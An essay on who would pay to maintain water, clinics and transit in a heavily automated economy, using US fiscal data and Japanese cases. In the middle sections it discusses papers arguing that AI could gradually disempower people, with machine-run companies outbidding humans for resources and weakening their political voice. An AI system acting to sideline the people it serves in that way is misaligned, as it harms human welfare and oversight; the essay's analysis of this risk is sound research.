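# Paying for human infrastructure in an automated economy

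## What human infrastructure is and who pays for it

Human infrastructure means lasting facilities that serve people's own needs and that machines do not use: sanitation, housing, clinics and passenger transport. American politicians have also used the phrase for child care and schooling, but the narrower, physical sense is the one that matters for automation. Pipes, buildings and track last for decades only if somebody keeps repairing them, and the money for repairs comes largely from what people earn and produce. In a heavily automated economy, where machines do most paid work and wages make up only a small part of income, the usual sources of funding would provide far less money. Some writers argue that every one of them would disappear. Judging that argument requires knowing who pays now and who would cover the costs if one of them stopped paying.

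### What machines need too

A data centre or an automated factory needs electricity, a data network and roads for deliveries, so its owner has a reason to keep them working whether or not anyone lives nearby. Nobody has that kind of reason to maintain the sewer under a residential street. Infrastructure is human if it serves people, regardless of who or what does the work. A driverless bus is therefore human infrastructure, because it carries people.

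Most networks serve both people and machines, so only part of each network is human infrastructure. Many data centres, for example, cool their servers by evaporating water, and some draw it from the municipal mains that supply homes. The operator of such a centre needs the trunk main and the pumps, but not the branch pipes that run to homes, and often not treatment to drinking standard. A city could therefore maintain its trunk main well while letting the branch pipes decay. The power grid divides similarly between the substation and the last stretch of wire to a house, as do roads between the freight highway and the cul-de-sac.

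Sharing a network with machines does not determine who pays for it, either. Freight companies depend on highways, yet taxpayers at large cover about half of the state and local cost. According to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Transportation Public Finance Statistics (TPFS)*, American state and local governments spent about $263 billion on highways in 2024. Charges on road users, such as fuel taxes and tolls, brought in $130.9 billion of that, and other taxes and general funds supplied the remaining $132.1 billion.

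### The three payers

The user of a service is the person who receives it. The payer covers its cost and may not be the user. There are three kinds of payers: residents, employers who need healthy and housed workers, and governments, which depend on residents for tax revenue. The United States publishes figures on all three, but in different places and on different bases.

Residents pay most visibly for water and housing. Public spending on water supply and wastewater was $173 billion in 2023, according to *The Federal Environment for Surface Transportation Infrastructure* (Shirley, 2025), a presentation by a Congressional Budget Office analyst. Only $7 billion of that was federal. The rest passed through state and local governments, but much of it came from water bills rather than taxes; *U.S. Municipal Water & Sewer Rate Index* (2026), from the market research firm Bluefield Research, describes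 ratepayers as the cornerstone of municipal operating budgets. *U.S. Water & Sewer Market Size and Household Spending Report* (2025), from the bill-payment company doxo, estimates that the average household pays $86 a month for water and sewers. Rent and mortgage payments are much larger. doxo counts both among the thirteen most common household bills, which together come to $3.45 trillion a year.

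It is harder to tell who ultimately pays for health care, because the party that pays a clinic often doesn't bear the cost. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the public insurance programmes for the old and the poor, therefore traces each dollar to a "sponsor", the party ultimately responsible for financing it. According to CMS's *National Health Expenditures 2024 Highlights*, households sponsored 28% of the country's $5.3 trillion in health spending. Out-of-pocket payments were only 11% of the total. The rest of the households' share was insurance premiums and the payroll taxes, deducted from wages, that fund Medicare, the programme for the old.

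Employers paid another 18%, or $967 billion. Private employers paid 72% of the cost of job-based insurance and their workers paid the rest, a split that CMS calls relatively stable. Most economists think workers also bear much of the employers' share through lower wages. Employers also pay for some transport. A tax on the New York region's payrolls funds part of its transit authority's operating budget, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Mass Transit*. Both kinds of payment depend on having employees, so a firm that replaced all its staff with machines would owe no premiums and no payroll tax, however much it produced.

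Governments are by far the largest sponsor of health care. In 2024 the federal government financed 31% and state and local governments 16%, together about $2.5 trillion. The American Medical Association, using the same accounts, assigns the last 6.5% to other private sponsors. Governments pay an even larger share of the cost of public transport. State and local governments covered 51% of transit agencies' operating expenses in 2024 and the federal government 17%, according to the Eno Center for Transportation, a think tank. Fares covered 17.3%. The *2025 Public Transportation Fact Book* (2025), from the industry's trade association, APTA, reports $10.6 billion in fares and $61.5 billion in operating costs for 2023, which is nearly the same ratio.

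Much of this government money comes from residents, as does much of what employers pay. About 47% of state and local transit funding comes from sales taxes, which rise and fall with what people spend in shops. The federal government raises most of its revenue from taxes on personal incomes and payrolls. Unlike households, though, governments can change what they tax. Massachusetts, for example, now funds some of its transport from a new tax on millionaires.

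### Four terms for how the costs behave

A *fixed cost* stays the same however many people use the service. For example, a city has to repair a cracked water main whether it supplies forty houses or four.

In a *cross-subsidy*, some users pay more than their service costs so that others can pay less. For example, if a farmer at the end of a mile of pipe pays the same rates as people in town-centre flats, the people in the flats pay for part of the farmer's pipe.

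A *public good* is something that is hard to withhold from people who do not pay for it, and that one person can use without leaving less for others. For example, sewers that keep cholera out of a town protect even households that have never paid a sewer bill.

A *stranded asset* is a facility that loses its economic value before it wears out or before its owner has paid it off. For example, a sewage works becomes stranded when most of the town moves away while the bond that paid for it still has twenty years left.

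Real arrangements fit these definitions imperfectly. Of the federal tax on each gallon of motor fuel, 2.86 cents goes to public transport, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Surface Transportation Reauthorization* (2026). This would be a cross-subsidy from drivers to passengers, as people often describe it, only if drivers paid more than the roads cost, and the highway figures above show that general taxpayers subsidise drivers too. The arrangement lasts only as long as politicians protect it. The Secretary of Transportation has recommended sending the 2.86 cents to highways instead, without naming another source of money for most transit programmes.

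Public goods such as protection from floods and epidemics are difficult to charge for because, unlike tap water, they can't be shut off for a household that doesn't pay. One way to collect the money is to add a fee to a bill that people already have to pay. Portland, Oregon, did this in July 2026, when it added a "Flood Safety Benefit Fee" to its water and sewer bills, as announced in the City of Portland's *Portland sewer, stormwater, and water rates to increase July 1, 2026*.

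### A water network that loses half its payers

Take an invented water network with 10,000 households. Keeping up its pipes, pumps and treatment works costs $8 million a year regardless of how many people turn on a tap. Each household that it supplies adds $200 for things like chemicals and pumping energy. If everybody pays the same, then

bill = ($8,000,000 + $200 × households supplied) ÷ households paying

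When all 10,000 households are supplied and paying, the total is $10 million and each household's bill is $1,000. This is close to the median American water and sewer bill, which the trade magazine WaterWorld reports as $1,065 a year.

If half the households leave, the network loses $5 million in revenue but saves only $1 million in costs, because the pipes still run past the empty houses. The remaining 5,000 households must pay $9 million, or $1,800 each.

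Suppose instead that the same half stays but cannot pay. The network still supplies 10,000 households, so the total cost is still $10 million, and the 5,000 who can pay owe $2,000 each, which is $200 a year more than if the others had left. The utility can bring the bill back to $1,800 by cutting off the non-payers, but then 5,000 households would be living without running water next to everyone else in town.

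Higher bills may drive more households away, which raises the bill again for those who stay. In the town that lost half its people, the bill is $1,800. If 1,000 of the remaining households could afford $1,500 but not $1,800, and they move away too, the 4,000 who are left owe $2,200 each. If that is too much for another 1,000, the remaining 3,000 owe about $2,870 each.

This spiral need not end with an empty town. It stops at the first bill that everyone still on the network can and will pay. If the last 3,000 households will pay $2,870, the network stabilizes there, with fewer customers and higher bills than before. Whether the spiral stops, and at what bill, depends on people's incomes and on their alternatives, such as a private well, a septic tank or a cheaper town within reach. Moving is also expensive, so households may put up with a large rise in the water bill before they leave. Eastern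 Germany's housing after 1990 provides some evidence of how much customer loss leads to further loss in practice.

With 5,000 households left, the utility could instead keep the bill at the old $1,000 by cutting $4 million from its $8 million of upkeep. Because bills would stay the same, customers would notice nothing until mains began to burst years later. A data centre on the same main could keep the bill at $1,000 without those cuts if it contributed $4 million a year to the fixed costs, on top of paying for its own water. Shared networks matter because they make such a contribution possible, but it depends on the centre needing that particular main and on somebody making it pay that much.

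Portland says that its 2026 increase of 6.36% adds about $10.20 a month for a typical single-family home, which implies a new bill of a little over $2,000 a year for water, sewers and stormwater together. A typical household in a fairly prosperous city therefore already pays about what the payers in the invented town would owe if half their neighbours could not pay. The bill would probably be harder to pay in a town where half the people have lost their incomes, because the other half are unlikely to be rich.

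Water and sewer bills have been rising even though the number of payers hasn't collapsed. They rose 24.2% between 2020 and 2025 across 50 large cities, according to Bluefield Research's *Why Are U.S. Water and Sewer Bills Rising Faster Than Inflation?* (2026). Bluefield Research calculates elsewhere that covering a month's bill now takes an average of 11.5 hours of minimum-wage work. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimates in *Water Affordability Landscape* that between 12.1 million and 19.2 million households lack affordable access to water services, and it lists job loss among the causes. EPA puts the cost of the unaffordable bills at $5.1 billion to $8.8 billion a year.

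That is only 3% to 5% of the $173 billion in total spending, and a single national network could spread it across enough customers that few would care. But the country has about 50,000 community water systems, and customers of one do not ordinarily cover the losses of another. *Broke and On Their Own* (Walton, 2026), reported for the water news service Circle of Blue, found the most severe problems, including high rates, mainly in the thousands of small systems that serve from a few dozen to a few thousand people. When a factory closes, a system that small can lose a large share of its paying customers at once.

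### Four questions to put to each case

Nobody can yet observe a heavily automated economy, but some places and services have already lost one of their payers. They include Japanese villages whose residents left and American hospitals whose patients stayed but lost the insurance that paid for their care. The same four questions apply to all of them.

1. Which payer did the service lose: residents, employers or government? A town can lose its main employer and keep its state grants, or the reverse, and the remedies differ.
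2. Did the people stay? An empty house needs no water. A household without an income needs as much as it ever did, and automation by itself gives people no reason to disappear.
3. Who stepped in, and what did they get out of it? A national government, a company with its own use for the network and a charity have different reasons to start paying, and different reasons to stop.
4. In what state did the service end? Here the bill is a poor guide, since a utility can hold it down for years by letting the pipes go. The better evidence is physical: whether the water is safe to drink, whether the train still runs, how far away the nearest open clinic is.

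## The argument that an automated economy would let it decay

The people who use sewers, clinics and trains also do most of the economy's work and pay most of its taxes, so governments and employers have practical reasons to keep them healthy and housed. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could remove those reasons bit by bit, without any machine turning against its owners. The paper contrasts this with the sudden takeovers that most writing on AI risk describes.

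People keep the economy working in their favour partly on purpose, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that firms need workers, which benefits people without any deliberate effort. Firms pay workers, who then have money to buy what firms produce. American consumer spending is fairly stable at around 70% of GDP, and labour has received around 60% of GDP for over a century. If AI does the work, people will no longer get that money as wages, and somebody would have to decide to provide it another way.

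The result could be mild or severe. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay well off through dividends or government transfers, but their share of a fast-growing economy shrinks and they lose influence over what it produces. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. Decaying infrastructure is part of this severe version. The authors write that the economy might come to serve machines so completely that it "fails to maintain infrastructure and supply chains which are critical for human survival."

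That passage is one paragraph with no model or data, but it predicts an order of events. Goods that need a lot of land, energy or material would become expensive first, and some necessities would later become unavailable. Entertainment could stay abundant throughout because cognitive work would be cheap, so a family could have as many personalised films as it wanted while lacking a working sewer.

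Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine look at the same change from the payers' side in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). In their account, states and large companies invest in ordinary people because people bring in money, as taxpayers and workers, and because they can threaten their rulers' hold on power, through elections or revolt. A state that builds roads, public transport and schools gets some of its money back when residents earn more. Once AI replaces their labour, that return disappears. The state would live on taxes from AI companies, much as some states live on oil, though oil states have varied widely in how they treat their residents.

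Drago and Laine write that such states invest just enough to get the oil out of the ground, onto trucks and to the port. For a water network, that would mean repairing little beyond the trunk main. They also argue that people's preference for human teachers would not protect schools, because nobody with money would have an incentive to fund them. The same reasoning applies to clinics.

Put together, the two works give an argument with four premises:

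1. Wages shrink, so residents have less to pay with.
2. Human spending shrinks relative to spending on machines, so suppliers turn to serving machines.
3. Employers and states no longer gain anything from healthy, housed residents.
4. Nobody else pays.

Everything depends on the last one. Children pay nothing for their own clinics today, and the clinics stay open because other people pay.

### Wages can lose ground without falling

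*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work and computing power keeps growing. Wages stay above zero because the computing power needed to replace a worker could be used for something else, so a worker can earn up to what it would cost to replicate her work by computer. That amount stays capped while the economy keeps growing, so the labour share, the part of national income paid to people for their work, approaches zero.

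Total wages nevertheless end up at least as high as before. If some workers walled themselves off and kept using the old technology, they would produce as much as they used to earn. A competitive economy already puts everyone where they add the most, so they must earn at least that much outside the wall. The proof assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs, a limitation that Restrepo points out and that matters for infrastructure. If the walled-off workers also need land and energy, they have to bid against the machine economy for them, and total wages can fall. In either case, individual workers can lose out, some suddenly.

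An economy could mostly serve machines if owners kept reinvesting, because their investment would create demand for what it produces. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) defines "breakaway" as the point at which savings from the income of machines and AI cover the investment needed to keep automating. Before that point, automation still draws on workers' savings, so very fast automation could cut off its own funding by destroying wages. In the paper's model, an extra step of automation can lower total output and still make automation less dependent on workers' savings, because it moves income towards the people whose savings finance the machines.

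Reinvestment on that scale could leave little for anyone else. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a "Hollow Economy" in which AI agents absorb so many resources that people with high nominal wealth lack functioning infrastructure. The paper also describes a stable alternative, in which agents produce enough to cover their own costs and pay for far more human consumption.

A fall in people's share of spending harms the infrastructure they use through prices, if machine owners bid up the land, energy and materials that sewers and homes also need. Suppose people spend $70 out of every $100 today, and the economy grows tenfold to $1,000 while they still spend $70. Their share drops to 7%, but a firm that repairs sewers has the same customers with the same money, so it has no reason to stop unless its own costs have gone up.

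*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. A war or a political backlash could stop automation halfway, with many people still in paid work. This risk makes the scenario's end state less likely, but has little bearing on how people would live if it arrived.

### What happens to tax revenue

Government has the most room to step in and pay, so a lot depends on whether it would still have money. In *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Price and Suresh (2026) calculate that 84% of US federal revenue in 2024 came from individual and payroll taxes. This figure somewhat overstates the dependence on wages, since individuals also pay tax on dividends, capital gains and business income, but taxes on wages clearly make up most of it.

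They simulate an AI that replaces 10% of workers and one that replaces all of them, and the results depend on how much the AI costs. If a few companies own it and charge monopoly prices, most of the saved wages turn into profit, which the government can tax. Corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match the rates on labour. If competition instead pushes the price of AI down to what it costs to run, there is little profit to tax, and falling prices benefit shoppers but reduce revenue further.

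The gap between taxes on labour and capital comes more from what people actually pay than from the headline rates. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) lists the top federal rates as 37% on labour income, 21% on corporate profits and 23.8% on long-term capital gains. A shareholder who paid both capital taxes in full would keep about 60% of the profit (0.79 × 0.762), slightly less than the 63% a top earner keeps of wages taxed at the top rate. But much of the stock is held in retirement accounts and endowments that escape the capital gains tax, and other shareholders can defer it for years by not selling. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) assumes an effective rate of 15% on the extra capital income from AI, compared with an average of 25.9% on the income of the richest fifth of households.

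*AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, puts the danger much lower. Its simple model starts with a labour share of 57% and tax revenue of $4.7 trillion, and calculates how far the labour share would have to drop before revenue fell below that level. The threshold is about 52% in the first year, but it falls as the economy grows, reaching about 21% by the tenth year. ITIF considers such a drop close to impossible, because the share has fallen by an average of only 0.1% a year over 73 years.

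The calculation is less reassuring than it looks because it counts inflation as growth. Revenue in the model rises by over 4% in one year, from $4.7 trillion to about $4.9 trillion, and roughly half of that increase is inflation. A government that collected the same number of dollars after ten years of rising prices could repair far fewer pipes. With growth of 2% a year, close to the real rate, the same method gives a threshold of about 39% in the tenth year. But the model also exaggerates the loss of revenue, because it subtracts the tax lost on wages without adding any tax on the profits that replace them.

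ITIF argues mainly from history. From the 1950s to 2023, the labour share stayed largely between 57% and 64% despite enormous changes in technology, and most displaced workers found other jobs. This is a reason to doubt that the economy will become heavily automated. If it did, wages would by definition be a small part of income, and the labour share would probably be below any of these thresholds.

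Growth could make up for some of the lost tax. *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (Iselin and Nunn, 2026), a Yale Budget Lab study, projects that rapid AI growth could add up to $216 billion to federal revenue by 2030. Dynan and colleagues look thirty years ahead. In their most drastic scenario, AI adds a percentage point a year to productivity growth, the number of workers falls by 6%, and all the extra income goes to capital owners in the richest fifth. Federal debt still ends up 49% of GDP lower than it would have been without the AI boom. If well-paid workers shared in the gains, it would be 94% of GDP lower.

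But lower government debt doesn't mean that infrastructure such as sewers will be maintained. In the mildest scenario from Dynan and colleagues, debt falls by 39 percentage points of GDP, and 30 of those points come from spending on things like transport and benefits growing more slowly than the economy. Higher revenue relative to GDP contributes only 2. Dynan and colleagues doubt that politicians would let this spending shrink relative to GDP, since most of it has held steady by that measure for decades.

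Federal figures also leave out most public spending on water, nearly all of which passes through state and local governments. Agrawal and Fox (2026) study state and local finances in *The Smarter State?* and expect AI to shift income from labour towards capital and tax bases towards consumption. They see this mostly as an extension of problems that e-commerce and remote work already pose for states, such as how to apply a sales tax to digital services. AI could also help governments to collect taxes and cut costs, especially in labour-intensive services like schools. They conclude that AI reinforces the old trade-offs of local finance rather than overturning them.

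That seems plausible for a moderate change, in which people still have money to spend. If households lost most of their income, revenue from taxes on their purchases, such as the sales taxes that help fund public transport, would shrink. States and cities could not borrow to cover the shortfall, because their own rules keep their operating budgets close to balance. Agrawal and Fox add that AI may favour larger jurisdictions, which have more data. If so, the small towns whose water systems already struggle would gain the least.

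Raising the corporate tax rate may not be enough in a highly automated economy. Brookings' *Future tax policy* describes a hypothetical later stage in which AI systems run companies and reinvest most of the surplus in data centres and power plants. These companies would report little taxable profit, and today's tax system would collect little from them, however large they became.

### Why a useful clinic can fail an economic test

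In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson worked out how much of a public good a society should provide. Someone who buys bread compares the price with what the loaf is worth to her alone. Everybody benefits at once from the same public good, so its cost has to be compared with what it is worth to all of them together. For a single project, Samuelson's condition amounts to

build if WTP₁ + WTP₂ + … + WTPₙ ≥ cost

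where WTP is a person's willingness to pay, the most that he or she would give up to have it.

A town of 4,000 residents might consider a $2 million clinic to vaccinate people and stop outbreaks. If each resident is willing to pay $600 for it, the clinic is worth $2.4 million to them, which is more than it costs. It may still never open if the town relies on donations, because each resident can hope that the others will pay. This is why towns usually fund such things with taxes.

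If everyone's income halves and willingness to pay halves with it, the total falls to $1.2 million and the clinic fails, though it would prevent as many cases of measles as before. Taxes do not solve this problem. If the council charged every resident $500 to build the clinic anyway, it would take more than the clinic is worth to them, because they now need the money for food and rent.

Employers and governments belong in the sum too. If a local factory would pay $800,000 to keep its staff from falling ill, the total comes back to $2 million and the clinic just passes, but a factory without staff would pay nothing. In these terms, the claim about lost stakes is that several large amounts drop out of the sum while the residents' own amounts shrink.

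Officials appraise real projects using standard values for things like an hour saved or a death prevented, rather than surveying each town. In an automated economy, the results would depend heavily on what those values were tied to. The US Department of Transportation values an hour saved on a local personal trip at half the median household's hourly income, and an hour of business travel at median pay plus benefits. These are national figures, so an hour in a poor town counts for as much as an hour in a rich one. The department also updates its value for preventing a death in line with workers' real earnings. If median income and earnings halved nationwide, a faster or safer bus would be worth half as much in an appraisal, however large GDP had become.

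British transport appraisal raises both values in line with GDP per person. If GDP per person grew tenfold, the value of a saved hour would too, even if most passengers were no richer. Appraisers could then value the same bus ten times as highly as now in Britain and half as highly in America.

Some governments also allow *distributional weights*, which make a benefit count for more if it goes to someone poor. In the 2022 edition of the Green Book, the British Treasury's guide to appraisal, the weight is the ratio of the median income to the person's income, raised to the power of 1.3. Someone on half the median income gets a weight of about 2.5. If incomes in our town started at the median and have halved only there, its $1.2 million of benefits counts as almost $3 million and the clinic passes again.

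Distributional weights can help justify the spending only if richer taxpayers pay for it. If the town's own residents bear the cost, the same weight applies to the $2 million cost, which then counts as $4.9 million. If incomes halve across the country, the median halves too and the weight returns to one.

### Could a much richer economy simply afford it?

Owners would presumably automate most work because they could produce far more that way. The economy as a whole would then be much richer, and the cost of keeping up some sewers and clinics might look trivial. Let s be the share of GDP that infrastructure takes today. If GDP grows g-fold and the cost of the same infrastructure grows k-fold, both after inflation, then

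new share = s × k ÷ g

American governments have spent between 2% and 3% of GDP on transport and water for decades, so we can take s as 2.5%. If GDP grows tenfold and unit costs do not change (k = 1), the share falls to 0.25%. If unit costs also rise tenfold (k = 10), the share stays at 2.5%, which the country can evidently afford because it spends that much now. The burden grows only if unit costs rise faster than GDP. For example, if GDP doubled while unit costs rose fivefold, the share would rise to 6.25%.

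The 2.5% includes highways, which machines also use, and leaves out housing and most health care. Health spending is about 18% of American GDP. If the economy grew tenfold and unit costs stayed the same, even health spending would fall to 1.8% of GDP.

But tenfold growth takes 24 years at 10% a year and 116 years at 2%. In Dynan and colleagues' most drastic scenario, GDP after thirty years is only 35% higher than it would have been without the AI boom. Affordability is therefore a strong reply to the argument when it is applied to the fully automated economy that Kulveit and colleagues have in mind, but a weaker one for the decades before it, when wages might fall before much of the new wealth exists.

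Whether k stays low depends on the inputs that infrastructure needs. Machines that dig trenches and lay pipe would lower k, but land, energy and materials could raise it. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to outbid people for these resources. If the supply of a resource cannot grow and its owners keep the same share of national income, its price rises as fast as GDP.

Suppose labour accounts for half the cost of repairing a sewer, and land, energy and materials for the other half. If labour becomes 90% cheaper, and the other inputs become ten times as expensive because the economy is ten times as large, then k is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 10, or 5.05. Infrastructure then takes about 1.3% of GDP, half its current share. For k to reach 10, the other inputs would have to become about twenty times as expensive. If their supply stayed fixed, their owners would then receive about twice their present share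 of national income. That is conceivable, but Restrepo thinks AI would also expand the supply of limiting resources such as energy and land. Urban housing looks more exposed than water, because land makes up much of the price of a city home and a buried pipe needs hardly any.

The formula's main weakness is that it treats the whole country as one payer. A household that earns $50,000 a year and pays $1,000 of it for water spends 2% of its income on water. If its income halves and the bill stays the same, it spends 4%, even if the country has become ten times richer. Affordability refutes the claim that nobody could pay for human infrastructure, but does not establish whether anybody would.

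Laine himself accepted the first point in an earlier post, *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*. He wrote that with strong enough AI, governments could pay everyone a basic income, so the danger is not a lack of material comfort. He calculated that if American billionaires gave 1% of their wealth to people abroad, their wealth would have to double sixteen times for the gifts to equal $500,000 for every person on Earth. In an economy that doubled every few months, this would not take long.

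### Owners, recipients and voters

Residents could go on paying if dividends replaced their wages. People who owned part of the machine economy would grow richer with it and have more to spend on water and homes than before, but most people own very little of it. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, reports that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth at all or owe more than they own, and 42% hold no stocks. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything, American income before redistribution scores 0.42, wealth 0.75 and public stocks well over 0.9.

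About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is real estate, usually the home they live in. Trammell thinks almost no asset is worse suited to profit from automation than a cheap house. Machines have no use for it, and much of its value comes from being near other people, which matters less when nobody commutes to a job. Land might gain value, but it is a small part of what most homeowners own, since the price of a median American house would also buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. If cheap houses lose value, that is also a problem for towns, because American local governments raise much of their own revenue from property taxes.

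Broader ownership at the start might not last, either. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren (2024) thinks humanity could live off its capital as a rentier class, but he does not expect this to happen by default in a competitive AI economy, whatever people own at the start.

Transfers would reach the people without shares. If a basic income restored the incomes of the 4,000 residents, each of them would again be willing to pay $600 and the clinic would pass as it did at first. The council would still have to collect the money, but the residents would be able to pay. Drago and Laine object that the money for transfers would have to come largely from taxes on AI companies, and that any state that taxed them could fall behind its competitors. This worry is more serious for a small country than for the United States, where the leading companies have most of their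 staff and computers.

*The Intelligence Curse* argues that people matter to the powerful as a source of money and as a threat, and that automation directly removes only the first. A majority that has lost its wages can still vote. Drago and Laine accept that voters could force a democracy to share the wealth, and they think democracy is probably necessary for escaping the curse. They have little hope for autocracies, where AI surveillance and autonomous weapons would make revolt much less of a threat to the rulers.

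Kulveit and colleagues worry that votes would lose their power in democracies too, because companies would use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion. This is hard to test in advance, but *The Intelligence Curse* supports it with an example from ancient history. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite with bronze weapons and chariots could dominate everyone else. Iron later armed whole armies of ordinary men, and economic inequality fell. The essay concedes that institutions change slowly, but argues that in the long run they tend to serve whoever is useful.

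Retired people are the obvious counterexample. Most do no paid work, and no employer needs them healthy, yet Social Security and Medicare have political protection that other American benefits lack. Dynan and colleagues attribute this protection to the belief that retirees earned their benefits by working. A generation that had never had jobs would have just as many votes but could not claim to have earned its benefits that way.

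## Water and railways in rural Japan after the residents left

Japan's population is shrinking, and the countryside is emptying fastest. By 2050 the country will have about 17% fewer people than in 2024, and around 30% of municipalities will have lost more than half their residents, according to the Japanese transport ministry's *Society in 2050 and Issues for Water and Sewerage*. The water pipes and railway tracks are still the same length, and users are supposed to pay for most of their upkeep. Rural Japan therefore shows what happens to a service when the people who use it and pay for it leave.

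### How far water charges will rise

Japanese municipalities run most water utilities and have to cover the utilities' costs mainly from charges. In fiscal 2017 there were 1,926 public utilities, more than there were local governments, as Kambe points out in *Japan's Water Supply at a Crossroads*. Many of them have few customers to share the cost of their pipes.

EY Japan's *What Will Happen to Water Charges in an Age of Population Decline?* (2024) uses accounts from fiscal 2021 to forecast charges for 1,243 utilities up to 2046. In the forecast, each utility's income falls as the local population shrinks and each person uses 0.3% less water every year. Total use by factories, hospitals and offices falls by 0.6% a year, which reduces income disproportionately because large users pay about 2.3 times as much per cubic metre as households. EY Japan also assumes that subsidies shrink to zero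 by 2046, because utilities are meant to cover their own costs. Spending on new pipes and treatment works grows by 4% a year, while most other costs stay constant. Once a utility starts making a loss, EY Japan calculates the one-off price rise that would clear its accumulated losses by 2046.

On these assumptions, 96% of utilities would have to raise their charges, by 48% on average. The monthly bill for 20 cubic metres, about what a typical household uses, would rise from ¥3,317 to ¥4,895 before inflation. Over 25 years that is only 1.6% a year, which most households could probably afford. But the highest monthly bill at any utility would rise from ¥6,966 in 2021 to ¥25,837 in 2046, or about $170 at ¥150 to the dollar. The steepest rises would mostly be in small utilities and thinly populated areas, especially in Hokkaido and in the Chugoku and Shikoku regions of western Japan.

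Departing residents explain only part of the average rise. If costs were completely fixed, 17% fewer people each using 7% less water would raise the price of a cubic metre by about 30%. Much of the rest comes from ageing pipes and the assumed end of subsidies. EY Japan's previous forecast, in 2021, was a rise of 43%. The new forecast is higher because EY Japan now expects utilities to spend more on replacing pipes, even though the latest population projections improved the outlook for income.

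The forecast could be too high for utilities that scale down their networks, since EY Japan assumes that none do. It is probably too low for those that have nearly stopped replacing pipes, because it projects their investment from what they spend now. The second problem looks common, since between 2010 and 2021 the share of Japan's water pipes past their legal service life almost tripled, while the share that utilities replaced each year fell by about a fifth.

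Customers get little warning from their water bills that the pipes are ageing. In *The Effect of Ageing and Tariff Structure on Water Charges*, Yamashita, Akai and colleagues followed utilities over several years and found that those with older pipes charge households more, but the difference is close to zero. The link is clearer where utilities set prices by the diameter of the connection. Other utilities have a separate household tariff, and the researchers suspect that politicians find it hard to raise a price explicitly meant for households.

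### What the Yashio sewer collapse revealed

On 28 January 2025 a road junction in Yashio, north of Tokyo, caved in and a truck fell into the hole. Rescuers did not reach the driver's body until May. For about two weeks the authorities asked 1.2 million people upstream to use their drains as little as possible.

The road collapsed because of a sewer from 1983, nearly five metres wide and more than ten metres underground. The Committee on the Cause of the Yashio Road Collapse (2026), a panel of outside experts, found that hydrogen sulphide from the sewage had caused the concrete to corrode. Recovered pieces of the outer lining, originally 225 mm thick, had worn down to about 100 mm on average and 30 mm at the thinnest point. Soil had probably been leaking into the pipe through small gaps for a long time, leaving a cavity under the road.

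Saitama prefecture had contractors inspect the pipe every five years, most recently in fiscal 2021, when they floated a camera through it. Spray obscured the view for the first eight seconds, and the collapse later happened in that stretch. No rule required a second attempt, so the inspectors graded the whole section as moderately corroded, including the part they had not seen. The committee thinks the usable footage already justified the worst grade.

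Few of the officials involved had the experience to spot the mistake. Most of those who supervised the work had a year or two of experience with pipe inspection, and the official who checked the final report had 27 years in sewerage but none in inspecting pipes. Many of the engineers who knew how the tunnel was built had retired. The committee also notes that inspectors worked to tight budgets and short deadlines. But a correct grade might not have saved the road, because no existing method could repair so large a pipe while sewage was flowing through it, and nobody could stop the flow. The prefecture would have needed a drastic measure, such as building a second sewer to divert the sewage.

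This sewer system serves 1.4 million people, so rural decline does not explain the collapse. If anything, that makes it more worrying for small towns, which must maintain old pipes with far fewer engineers and customers. After the accident, the transport ministry asked cities to inspect large sewers that were at least thirty years old. Kitakyushu, an industrial city in the south-west, checked 49.1 km and found that 5.0 km needed work within a year, according to the city's *Results of the Nationwide Special Sewer Inspection* (2026). A committee of Saitama's prefectural assembly decided to ask for national funding to cover the cost of accidents on this scale, according to the assembly's summary of its February 2026 session.

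### The railway lines that JR Hokkaido could not keep up

When Japan split up its national railway in 1987, everybody expected the new company on the northern island of Hokkaido to lose nearly ¥50 billion a year, so it received a fund of ¥682.2 billion. At a return of 7.3%, the fund would earn ¥49.8 billion a year, roughly enough to cover the loss. Interest rates then fell and stayed low, which reduced the fund's income, according to the monthly *Jūmin to Jichi* (2018). By fiscal 2017, JR Hokkaido was losing ¥53 billion a year on its operations, and ¥20 billion even after counting the fund's earnings, according to the transport ministry's *Response to the Consumer Commission on JR Hokkaido's Fares* (2024).

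According to a ministry summary of its 2024 fare application, JR Hokkaido cut spending needed for safety in its hurry to improve its finances, and this contributed to a derailment and fire on the Sekisho line in 2011. Its losses grew when it started to spend enough on repairs again.

In November 2016 JR Hokkaido announced that it could not on its own maintain 13 sections of line, which totalled 1,237 km, about half its network. It sorted them by *transport density*, the average number of passengers per day on each kilometre of line. Railway PRO, a trade magazine, reported that the company planned to scrap three sections with a density below 200 and run buses instead. JR Hokkaido wanted the municipalities along eight others, with densities between 200 and 2,000, to share the costs. The last two sections, which included the branch to the former coal town of Yubari, also closed.

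All five sections marked for closure have now closed. Japan Trains Live, a railway information site, lists the dates: the Yubari branch in 2019, part of the Sassho line in 2020, most of the Hidaka line in 2021, the Furano–Shintoku section of the Nemuro line in 2024, and the Rumoi line in two stages, in 2023 and on 1 April 2026. In some places, storms had ended service before the official closure. Waves cut the Hidaka line in January 2015, and trains never ran again on the part that later closed.

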